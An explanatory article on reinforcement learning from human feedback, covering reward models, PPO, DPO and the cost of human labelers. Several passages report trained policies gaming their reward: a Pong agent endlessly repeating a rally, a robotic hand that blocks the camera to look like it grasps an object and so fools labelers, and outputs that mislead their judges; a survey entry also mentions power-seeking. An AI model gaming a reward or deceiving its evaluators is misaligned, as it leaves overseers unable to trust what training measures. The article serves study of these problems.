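# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: the cost of human judgement, labeler bias and the incentives of a learned reward

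## The problem RLHF addresses and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an artificial intelligence system towards goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. People compare two outputs and pick the better one. A separate model learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to produce outputs that this model predicts people will prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern version in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and video games. The method became widely known through the chatbot ChatGPT, and companies still use it to help turn language models into assistants.

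### From continuing text to answering questions

During pretraining, developers run a language model over a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, and adjust it until it assigns high probability to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Prompted with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then ran on about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 405B by training Llama 3.1 further, a stage developers call post-training. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3 produced two sentences, which said that Bush was president and gave the dates of his terms.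 Both models produced the fact, but only Tülu 3 put it in the form of an answer.

One way to train a language model to give good answers is to have people write them and train the model to imitate them. This works up to a point, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why imitating human text is not the same as producing good text. The imitation objective doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also pushes the model to reproduce the poor examples in the data. And once the model generates its own text, it can drift into situations that the examples never covered.

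The other obvious way is to define quality directly and maximise it. For summaries, researchers had long used ROUGE, an automatic measure of the overlap in wording between a summary and a reference text written by a person. Critics had already found that it tracks human judgements of quality poorly. An instruction such as "be helpful and honest" is much harder to turn into a formula. The formula would have to establish, for any question, whether the claims are true, whether they meet the need behind the question and whether something important is missing. A program can count features such as length or the number of sources, but these may increase while the answer gets worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) illustrated the same difficulty with a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. An engineer would have to define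 success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple definition often produces behaviour that meets the definition but isn't what the engineer wanted.

Most of RLHF's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. The system being trained is called the policy. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over the possible responses (the text the model returns) to a prompt (the text a user enters). A reward is a number attached to a response, and training shifts probability towards responses with higher rewards. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but advice has no such number until somebody supplies it. In RLHF the number comes from labelers, whom the developers pay to write example answers or compare responses. A comparison is a judgement that response A is better than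 response B for the same prompt.

Labelers cannot score every response that the policy produces in training. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes direct human scoring prohibitively expensive. They instead used a reward model, which learns from a limited number of human comparisons and then scores any response without a person present. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to assign consistent absolute scores.

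### The experiments of 2017 to 2020

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game in progress. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons trained the policy to perform nearly as well as it would have with the task's real reward. On Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave more mixed results. The best-known demonstration had no real reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, so the same people set the goal and judged the clips.

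Two years later Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Hired labelers now made the comparisons, each time choosing the best of four texts. For stylistic tasks, such as continuing a passage in a cheerful tone or with vivid physical description, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising took 60,000 comparisons, and the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, skipping irrelevant openings. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones that people had written, but not to those from a simple program that copied the first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers, who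 had been told to penalise inaccuracy, looked for copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, treated this as a supervision problem. They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. The project collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about five points. The gain was still clear, which made a strong case that the training objective can matter more than the size of the model, at least on a task this narrow.

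The number of comparisons grew from 900 to more than 60,000 partly because summaries are harder to judge than a robot's movements. Anyone can see within two seconds whether a robot is flipping in the air, but judging a summary also requires reading the post, and readers can reasonably disagree about what the summary should include.

### True reward, human judgement and proxy reward

The true reward is what the developers want from a response, such as correctness or usefulness, and nobody observes it directly. The human judgement is what a labeler decides in the time available, with the information on the screen. The proxy reward is the number that training maximises, which in RLHF is the reward model's prediction of the human judgement. The human judgement can differ from the true reward, and the proxy reward can differ from the human judgement. These two differences have different causes,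 though people often call all three "human preferences".

The reward model is a proxy for human judgement and can depart from it. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all comparisons at the start of training and none later. The policy reached situations the comparisons had not covered, where the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The comparisons in this test contained no errors, because a program with access to the game's real score made them.

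Labelers' judgements can also differ from the true reward. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the viewer and the object, which looked like progress towards a grasp because labelers saw only a flat image. A reward model that predicted these labelers perfectly would have rewarded this behaviour too.

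More comparisons or a larger reward model can bring the proxy closer to the judgement, but they do not correct an error that the labelers share, since additional labels of the same kind repeat it. It therefore matters a great deal what a project treats as its true reward. Stiennon and colleagues were unusually explicit that their target was summary quality according to their own judgement, and they hired labelers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. They could therefore check the labelers' judgements against their own. A developer whose product answers questions on medicine, law and programming has no such convenient standard.

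### Measuring the gap with a gold reward model

To measure how far a policy's proxy reward has diverged from its true reward, researchers would have to collect new human judgements at many points during training, and in large numbers, because the differences are often small. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large, fixed reward model. They called it the gold reward model and treated its score as the true reward.

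The gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that follows written instructions. It generated 100,000 artificial comparisons by scoring pairs of responses and always labelling the higher-scoring one as better. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy. At any point they could score the same responses with both models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

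*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation strictly, as a regime in which an increase in proxy reward decreases the true reward, and names the experiment by Gao and colleagues as the closest earlier empirical work. Artificial judges predate that experiment. Christiano and colleagues used the program that knew the real score, and Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of product reviews to stand in for labelers who prefer cheerful text.

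The set-up is cheap and repeatable, but it measures only how far the proxy departs from the judgement. The gold model's judgement is treated as the truth by definition, so the experiment cannot detect a policy that exploits mistaken judgement, as the robotic hand did. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Their gold model also gives the same score every time, which no group of labelers does. They also suggest that reward models may resemble one another more than any of them resembles a person, in which case the measured curves might not apply to training with real people.

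### Where the difficulties lie

Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems of RLHF by whether they arise in collecting feedback, in the reward model, in optimising the policy, or in training the reward model and policy jointly. They classed 13 of the survey's 23 problems as tractable, meaning that better practice could reasonably address them within RLHF. They classed the other 10 as fundamental, meaning that developers could overcome them only with a method that is no longer a form of RLHF.

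| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Six, including unrepresentative labelers, careless mistakes and judging from incomplete information | Four, including tasks too hard for people to judge and outputs that mislead their judges |
| Reward model | One: the difficulty and expense of evaluating reward models | Four, including a single reward for people who disagree, and reward hacking (gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true reward) |
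| Policy optimisation | Four, including weakness against hostile inputs and a loss of variety in responses | Two: failures in deployment despite correct rewards in training, and a tendency of optimal agents to seek power |
| Joint training | Two: shifts in the data as both models change, and the timing of fresh comparisons | None |

Eight of the ten fundamental problems concern the feedback or the reward model, so on this account a better optimisation algorithm would leave most of them unsolved. The classification separates careless judgements from hard ones because better working conditions and quality checks can reduce carelessness but can't enable labelers to judge work beyond their understanding. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

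The label "fundamental" needs some caution, because Casper and colleagues describe the distinction as soft and several of their own placements as marginal. For instance, they class a reward model's failure to generalise from correct labels as fundamental, although they say that better sampling can and should reduce it. One reward function cannot represent a diverse society, but they concede that this is a limitation of AI alignment in general, so abandoning RLHF would not by itself remove it. Experiments support the survey's claims about human error, whereas its entry on power-seeking relies on a general argument that power is useful for almost any goal. The survey is best used to identify possible problems, each of which still needs its own evidence.

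### RLHF within post-training in 2026

RLHF was the central part of post-training in 2022, but Lambert describes it as one of several components in the September 2026 version of his textbook. Developers first use instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, to establish the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF, shapes style and subtle qualities that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. Reinforcement learning then improves performance on tasks where a program can verify the result, such as mathematics. Most innovation now happens in this last area.

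The recipes have also grown. Lambert estimates that the standard recipe of the early ChatGPT period used roughly 10,000 examples for imitation and 100,000 prompts with comparisons. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million of each, followed by a small run on problems with checkable answers. As of 2026, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, but their developers do not publish the full process, so outsiders cannot say how much of it still depends on human comparisons. Lambert, who has built open models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, still treats preference tuning as a core stage that developers cannot easily drop. A program can check a sum but not whether an explanation is clear or advice is tactful, so developers still train for those qualities against a model of people's preferences.

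## The three stages: demonstrations, reward model, policy optimisation

In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a base model, into a family of instruction-following models called InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in detail, and Lambert still lists it among the field's canonical recipes. The procedure's three stages are training the model to imitate written answers, training a reward model on labelers' rankings, and using reinforcement learning to optimise the model against that reward model.

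Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and answered delicate prompts. Most customer prompts came from people trying out an earlier InstructGPT model in OpenAI's web interface. Labelers wrote the first prompts used to train that earlier model, because people seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. In the reward-model data, 46% of customer prompts asked for new text such as a story or an advertisement, 12% asked an open question and 11% asked for ideas. Over 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

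| Stage | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Demonstrations | About 13,000 | Labelers 11,295, customers 1,430 | A written answer |
| 2. Reward model | About 33,000 | Labelers 6,623, customers 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| 3. Policy optimisation | About 31,000 | Customers only | Nothing |

### Stage 1: imitating written answers

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model as in pretraining, but on prompts followed by labelers' answers, so that each successive token (a word or word fragment) of the answer becomes more probable. The resulting supervised model already answers questions and follows simple instructions. It also produces most of the responses that labelers rank in stage 2. In stage 3, a version of it is both the policy's starting point and the reference policy, from which the trained policy should not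 move too far.

Imitation copies the flaws in human writing, so it can teach a model common false beliefs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. An assistant should know about the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

Demonstrations also include no answers marked as bad. Training on them raises the probability of the text a labeler wrote but doesn't indicate whether the model's other possible answers are nearly as good or dangerous. Lambert contrasts this with preference training, which works on whole responses and shows the model which is better and which kinds to avoid. Labelers can also recognise a better poem or explanation than they could write.

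InstructGPT provides some evidence that imitating demonstrations accurately differs from giving good answers. After one pass through the demonstrations, the model began to get worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which would normally be a reason to stop. Ouyang and colleagues still trained for sixteen passes because the extra training improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. They chose the final supervised models by the reward model's score rather than by accuracy of imitation.

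### Stage 2: turning rankings into scores

For each prompt in the second dataset, a labeler saw between four and nine responses, rated each from 1 to 7, answered questions about faults such as invented facts, and then ranked the responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses yield 6 and nine yield 36. Ouyang and colleagues discarded ties.

The researchers chose rankings to collect comparisons faster, but the comparisons within one ranking overlap heavily. When they shuffled all the comparisons into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass, learning peculiarities of the training examples and performing worse on new ones. Grouping all comparisons from one prompt together solved this and saved computation, since the model had to process each response only once.

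A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Where the original layer produces a probability for every possible next token, the new one produces a single number for the whole response. Labelers never supply such numbers, so training needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

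P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1 point more than B, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. If their scores are equal, the chance is 50%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, with y_w as the response that won and y_l as the one that lost, it minimises the loss

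−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is small when the reward model gave the winner a much higher score and large when it confidently favoured the loser.

| Score gap | Predicted win rate of the higher-scoring response | Loss if it won | Loss if it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If labelers pick A over B 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the gap between their rewards is about 1. The gap therefore predicts how often people will choose one response over the other, which Stiennon and colleagues express as the log odds of winning. It doesn't directly measure how much better one response is. The model also assumes that gaps add up. If A leads B by 1 point and B leads C by 1 point, A must lead C by 2 points and win 88% of the time. The model therefore cannot represent a cycle in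 which labelers usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Only differences between scores for the same prompt have meaning. If the reward model gives two responses scores of 2 and 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will prefer the first. Adding 100 to both scores would leave the prediction and the loss unchanged, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the two versions. The added constant can also differ between prompts, because labelers only compare responses to the same prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and a score of 1 for an answer to a tax question therefore don't show that the poem is better. Doubling all scores, however, would widen the gap from 1 to 2 and raise the predicted win rate to 88%.

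Ouyang and colleagues shifted the reward model's scores so that the labelers' written answers averaged 0. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding to the scores any amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the best policy, so the choice of zero point is harmless in the next stage.

Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, including the one with 175 billion. A larger reward model could sometimes reach a lower loss, but its training was unstable and stage 3 would have needed much more computation. To test how well reward models generalise to new labelers, they divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the others. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The small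 drop suggests that the reward model learned more than the habits of individual labelers, although all the groups came from a single team working to the same instructions.

### Stage 3: reward with a price on drift

The policy starts as a copy of the supervised model. Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, y is a response to the prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), again over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and becomes large when the trained policy often gives responses that the reference policy would rarely have given. The coefficient β sets the price of this drift, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation of the reward.

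Small changes in token probabilities compound because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more probable than the reference policy does. The whole response is then almost 14,000 times as probable as under the reference policy, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 9.5. InstructGPT used β = 0.02, which gives a penalty of 0.19 for this response. A score advantage of 0.19 corresponds to a predicted win rate of only 55%, so the policy could move far from the reference for a modest gain in predicted preference.

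Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It encourages the policy to keep exploring different responses instead of collapsing onto a single type. It also keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. A reward model trained on ordinary summaries can't reliably score a bizarre one, and might score it far too high.

Developers cannot directly compare β between projects, because its effect depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling both β and all the scores would leave the best policy unchanged. The coefficient can also change during training. *Baichuan 2* (2023) reports that in the final stage of training two openly released chat models, β fell from 0.2 to 0.005 over 350 iterations. This kept the policy close to the reference at first and let it move more freely later.

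### The PPO loop and its four models

Optimising this objective is harder than imitation, since a response consists of separate tokens that the policy has picked at random. Ordinary training methods need to work out how a tiny change in each parameter would change the score, but they cannot trace the score back through those random picks. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the score of each finished response. The classic pipeline uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which runs in a loop:

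1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. InstructGPT's batches had 512 prompts.
2. The reward model gives each finished response a score.
3. The reference policy calculates how probable it would have found the same tokens. The training program subtracts β times the log ratio from the reward.
4. The training program updates the policy, raising the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lowering the probability of those that led to less. The updated policy then writes the next batch.

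InstructGPT went through 256,000 responses, or 500 batches. Since the dataset had about 31,000 prompts, the policy answered each one about eight times.

For step 4, a separate value model predicts at each token how much reward the response will eventually receive. PPO uses the advantage, which is the actual reward minus this prediction. For example, if the value model predicted 0.9 and the response received 1.2, the advantage is 0.3 and the tokens become more probable. If a response to an easier prompt also received 1.2 but the value model had predicted 1.5, the advantage is -0.3 and its tokens become less probable. The value model is trained at the same time to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

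The advantage comes from a limited sample, so a large update based on it could damage the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a safeguard against this. PPO divides a token's new probability by its probability when the policy wrote the response. Once this ratio leaves a chosen range in the rewarded direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective. InstructGPT's range was 0.8 to 1.2, so if a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% brought no further gain until the policy produced a new batch.

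This clipping limits how far a single update can move the policy from its previous version, whereas the KL penalty limits the policy's total distance from the fixed reference policy. With clipping alone, a policy could still end up very far from where it started after 500 small updates.

The procedure uses four models at once:

| Model | Starting point in InstructGPT | Learns during stage 3 | What it provides |
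|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Supervised model | Yes | Responses |
| Reference policy | Same supervised model | No | Token probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | Reward model from stage 2 | No | A score for each response |
| Value model | Copy of the reward model | Yes | Expected reward at each token |

Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO required two networks with 175 billion parameters and two with 6 billion. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues found in *Efficient RLHF* (2023) that PPO needs over three times the memory of supervised fine-tuning, and estimated 220 gigabytes for a policy with 7 billion parameters. They reduced this to 68 gigabytes with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. Switching off the added parameters turns the policy back into the reference policy, so the two can share one copy of the large network.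 In the same test, most of the time went to generating and evaluating responses, which took 17.2 seconds per response, compared with 1.5 seconds for the update.

*HetRL* (2025) explains that a newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), speeds up training by omitting the value model. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. PPO remains in use as a reference point, and *RPEG* (2026), a paper on more efficient training for reasoning models, still describes it with the same four models, two of them trainable.

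### What the training changed in InstructGPT

Labelers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 was at a disadvantage because it had not been trained to treat a prompt as an instruction. Adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt reduced InstructGPT's win rate to 71%.

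The comparison with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model is more informative about RLHF, because that model had been through stage 1 but not stages 2 and 3. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to it 73% of the time, so the reward model and policy optimisation improved the model substantially even after demonstrations had taught it to answer instructions.

InstructGPT also improved on some measures other than overall preference. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarising, it invented information in 21% of its responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but no fewer without that request. It showed no improvement on tests of social bias.

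The main evaluation measured what the project's own labelers preferred, on new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also hired labelers who had produced no training data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. During training, labelers were told to put helpfulness to the user first, even above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluation they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues postponed the question of when a model should refuse a request, and they name InstructGPT's tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation.

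The model also made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of an altered state. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it said the result was impossible to predict accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this hedging arose partly because they had told labelers to reward admissions of uncertainty, and the reward model may have learned to favour hedging in general.

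RLHF made the model worse at some established tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues largely fixed this by mixing updates on ordinary pretraining text into PPO, which hardly changed labelers' preference for the model's outputs. Increasing β to keep the policy closer to the reference policy worked less well, because it reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores. The final training runs for stages 1 and 3 together took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had spent on pretraining GPT-3, not counting the experiments that preceded those runs.

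### The ideal policy

The objective of stage 3 has an exact solution. If a policy could take any form at all, the best one would be

π_ideal(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, take the reference policy's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues credit the result to earlier work, and it takes only a few lines to derive. The definition of π_ideal gives r = β · log(π_ideal/π_ref) + β · log Z. Putting this into the objective for a single prompt cancels the reference policy and leaves

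β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ideal)

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum when π equals π_ideal.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy produces A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. A's weight stays at 0.8 × e^0 = 0.8, and B's weight is 0.2 × e^(1/β).

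| β | Weight of A | Weight of B | Ideal probability of A | Ideal probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | – | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.48 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 4,405 | 0.02% | 99.98% |

At β = 0.5, a policy that always answered B would have a reward of 1 and a KL penalty of 0.80, for a total of 0.20. The unchanged reference policy would also total 0.20, with a reward of 0.20 and no penalty. The ideal mixture has a reward of 0.65 and a penalty of 0.24, for a total of 0.41. It still answers A about a third of the time, even though the reward model scores B higher.

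Training multiplies the odds of B against A by exp((r(B) − r(A))/β). Adding the same number to both scores changes nothing, so the arbitrary zero point of stage 2 doesn't affect the result. Errors in the reward, however, affect the odds exponentially. If the reward model overrates a response by 0.5 points, its odds against a correctly scored alternative rise by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.5 and by a factor of 148 at β = 0.1. A response with a reference probability of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever its score. Under this objective, RLHF therefore shifts probability among responses that the reference policy could already produce, though some of them may have been so rare that no user would have seen them.

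Real training only approaches this policy, because PPO changes a finite network in limited steps and learns from a sample of responses. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a score advantage of 1 would multiply the odds by e^50, a 22-digit number. There is no sign in a run of 256,000 responses that the released model came near such an extreme.

### Best-of-n: selection without retraining

A developer with a reward model can use it without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the supervised model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Neither model's parameters change. In the example above, five attempts have a 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, chance of including at least one B, which is close to the result of the ideal policy at β = 0.5.

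The procedure is simple, and researchers often use it to test a reward model or as a baseline for PPO. Its drawback is that every answer takes n times as much computation to generate, whereas with PPO the developer runs the optimisation once, during training. In rejection sampling, which Lambert treats as a separate training method, developers also select the highest-scoring responses, but then fine-tune the model to imitate them.

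Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. A response wins by 0.01 points as surely as by 10, whereas the ideal policy for the KL-penalised objective responds to the size of the gap. This makes the strength of optimisation easy to control, because n is the only setting. To compare it with PPO, researchers commonly estimate the KL divergence from the reference policy as

log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Each fourfold increase in n eventually adds only about 1.4, so moving far from the reference policy in this way requires a very large n.

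*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) showed that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, can differ from the true value by an arbitrarily large amount. In the two-response example, a policy that always gives B has a KL divergence of log 5, or 1.61, and no policy that favours B can exceed this. The formula already gives a higher value at n = 16 and continues to grow with n. The discrepancy arises when the same response comes up repeatedly, so it should matter less for long texts, where two samples are rarely identical.

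### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula for the ideal policy to remove both the separate reward model and the PPO loop. They reversed it, so that it gives the reward for which a particular policy would be ideal:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) is hopeless in practice, because it requires a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. The predicted probability that labelers prefer y_w to y_l then depends only on the policy and the reference policy. Putting it into the loss of stage 2 gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

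−log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

The ideal policy from the example can serve as a check. At β = 0.5, it raised B from 20% to 65% and lowered A from 80% to 35%. Half the logarithm of 65/20 is 0.59, and half the logarithm of 35/80 is −0.41. The difference is 1, the same score gap that produced the policy, and it gives the same 73% win rate. Anyone who knows the two policies and β can therefore recover the reward differences without seeing the reward model. In this sense, a language model is "secretly a reward model", as the paper's subtitle puts it.

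DPO begins with a set of comparisons and a reference policy, normally the supervised model that produced the responses. If developers use someone else's comparisons and don't have that model, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning a reference policy on the preferred responses. For each comparison, training calculates the probability of both responses under the policy and the frozen reference policy, then adjusts the policy to reduce the loss, which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. The adjustment is largest where the policy's implied scores rank the two responses in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

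DPO needs two models instead of four, and the policy generates no new text during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or exceeded it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. These results are good evidence for the simpler method at that scale, but they don't show that it would do as well on much larger models or on the wide range of requests that InstructGPT received.

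In theory, DPO and classic RLHF have the same ideal solution if they fit the same preferences perfectly. With a limited number of comparisons, they can arrive at different policies. PPO keeps generating new responses and scoring them with the reward model, including kinds of response that labelers never saw. Standard DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset, so if the policy develops a new fault during training, no score or comparison records it. DPO also inherits any flaws in the comparisons. It still depends on people choosing between responses, and on the Bradley-Terry assumption that a single score for each response explains their choices.

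## What human comparisons cost and what more of them buy

Developers need comparisons for both PPO and DPO, and they bought many more of them once chatbots became products. Meta reported collecting over a million human comparisons for its Llama 2 models, released in July 2023, at least fifteen times the number Stiennon and colleagues had collected for summaries three years earlier. Lambert notes that Meta collected them in 14 stages.

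Counts like these can exaggerate how much people contributed, especially when the comparisons come from rankings. A labeler who ranks nine responses produces 36 comparisons. But nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders, so the ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent yes-or-no judgements could carry.

### The price of one comparison

The labour cost of a comparison that ends up in the training data is roughly

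w × t × (1 + q) / u

where w is the hourly pay, t is the time in hours that a labeler spends on the comparison, q is the extra time that reviewers spend as a fraction of t, and u is the share of comparisons that the developer keeps.

The time a comparison takes depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds to compare two short video clips. Reading two 500-word answers takes four minutes at 250 words a minute, and checking their claims adds to that. Clients also limit the time. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert, whom it calls Victoria, whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task soon after she started and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. A shorter limit lowers t, but some of the saving is lost if hurried labelers make more judgements that the developer has to discard.

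Hourly pay varies even more. Much of the recent reporting concerns Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data and has had OpenAI and Anthropic as clients. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* ("How much doctors and lawyers earn from training AI"), from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, lists Mercor's advertised rates and its estimates for the wider industry. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* adds rates for some less expected professions, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives the highest figure, from October 2026.

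| Work | Dollars per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 12–25 | Industry estimate, in Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer | 31 | Mercor's summary of data from pay sites, in Dagens PS |
| Video editor | up to 45 | Mercor job, in Mint |
| Lawyer | 60–150 | Mercor advertisements, in Dagens PS |
| Average on Mercor | 111 | Mercor's website, in Dagens PS |
| Poet | up to 150 | Mercor job, in Mint |
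| Doctor | 110–250 | Mercor advertisements, in Dagens PS |
| Civil rights attorney | 400 | Recruiters' advertisements, in PYMNTS |

Most of these figures are offers rather than wages. Dagens PS, citing the broadcaster Yle, also reports that one company promised Swedish-speaking labelers €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3. Offers for similar work also differ widely. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily tally of advertised rates by the job board AITraining.jobs, listed an offer of $300 an hour from Surge AI for work in law, medicine and finance, and one of $24 from a firm called Volga Partners.

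The developer also pays the vendor. According to Dagens PS, Mercor pays out more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and its gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026. If the two figures cover the same period, roughly a quarter of what clients spend does not go to the experts. This is only a rough estimate because both figures are minimums and come from the company.

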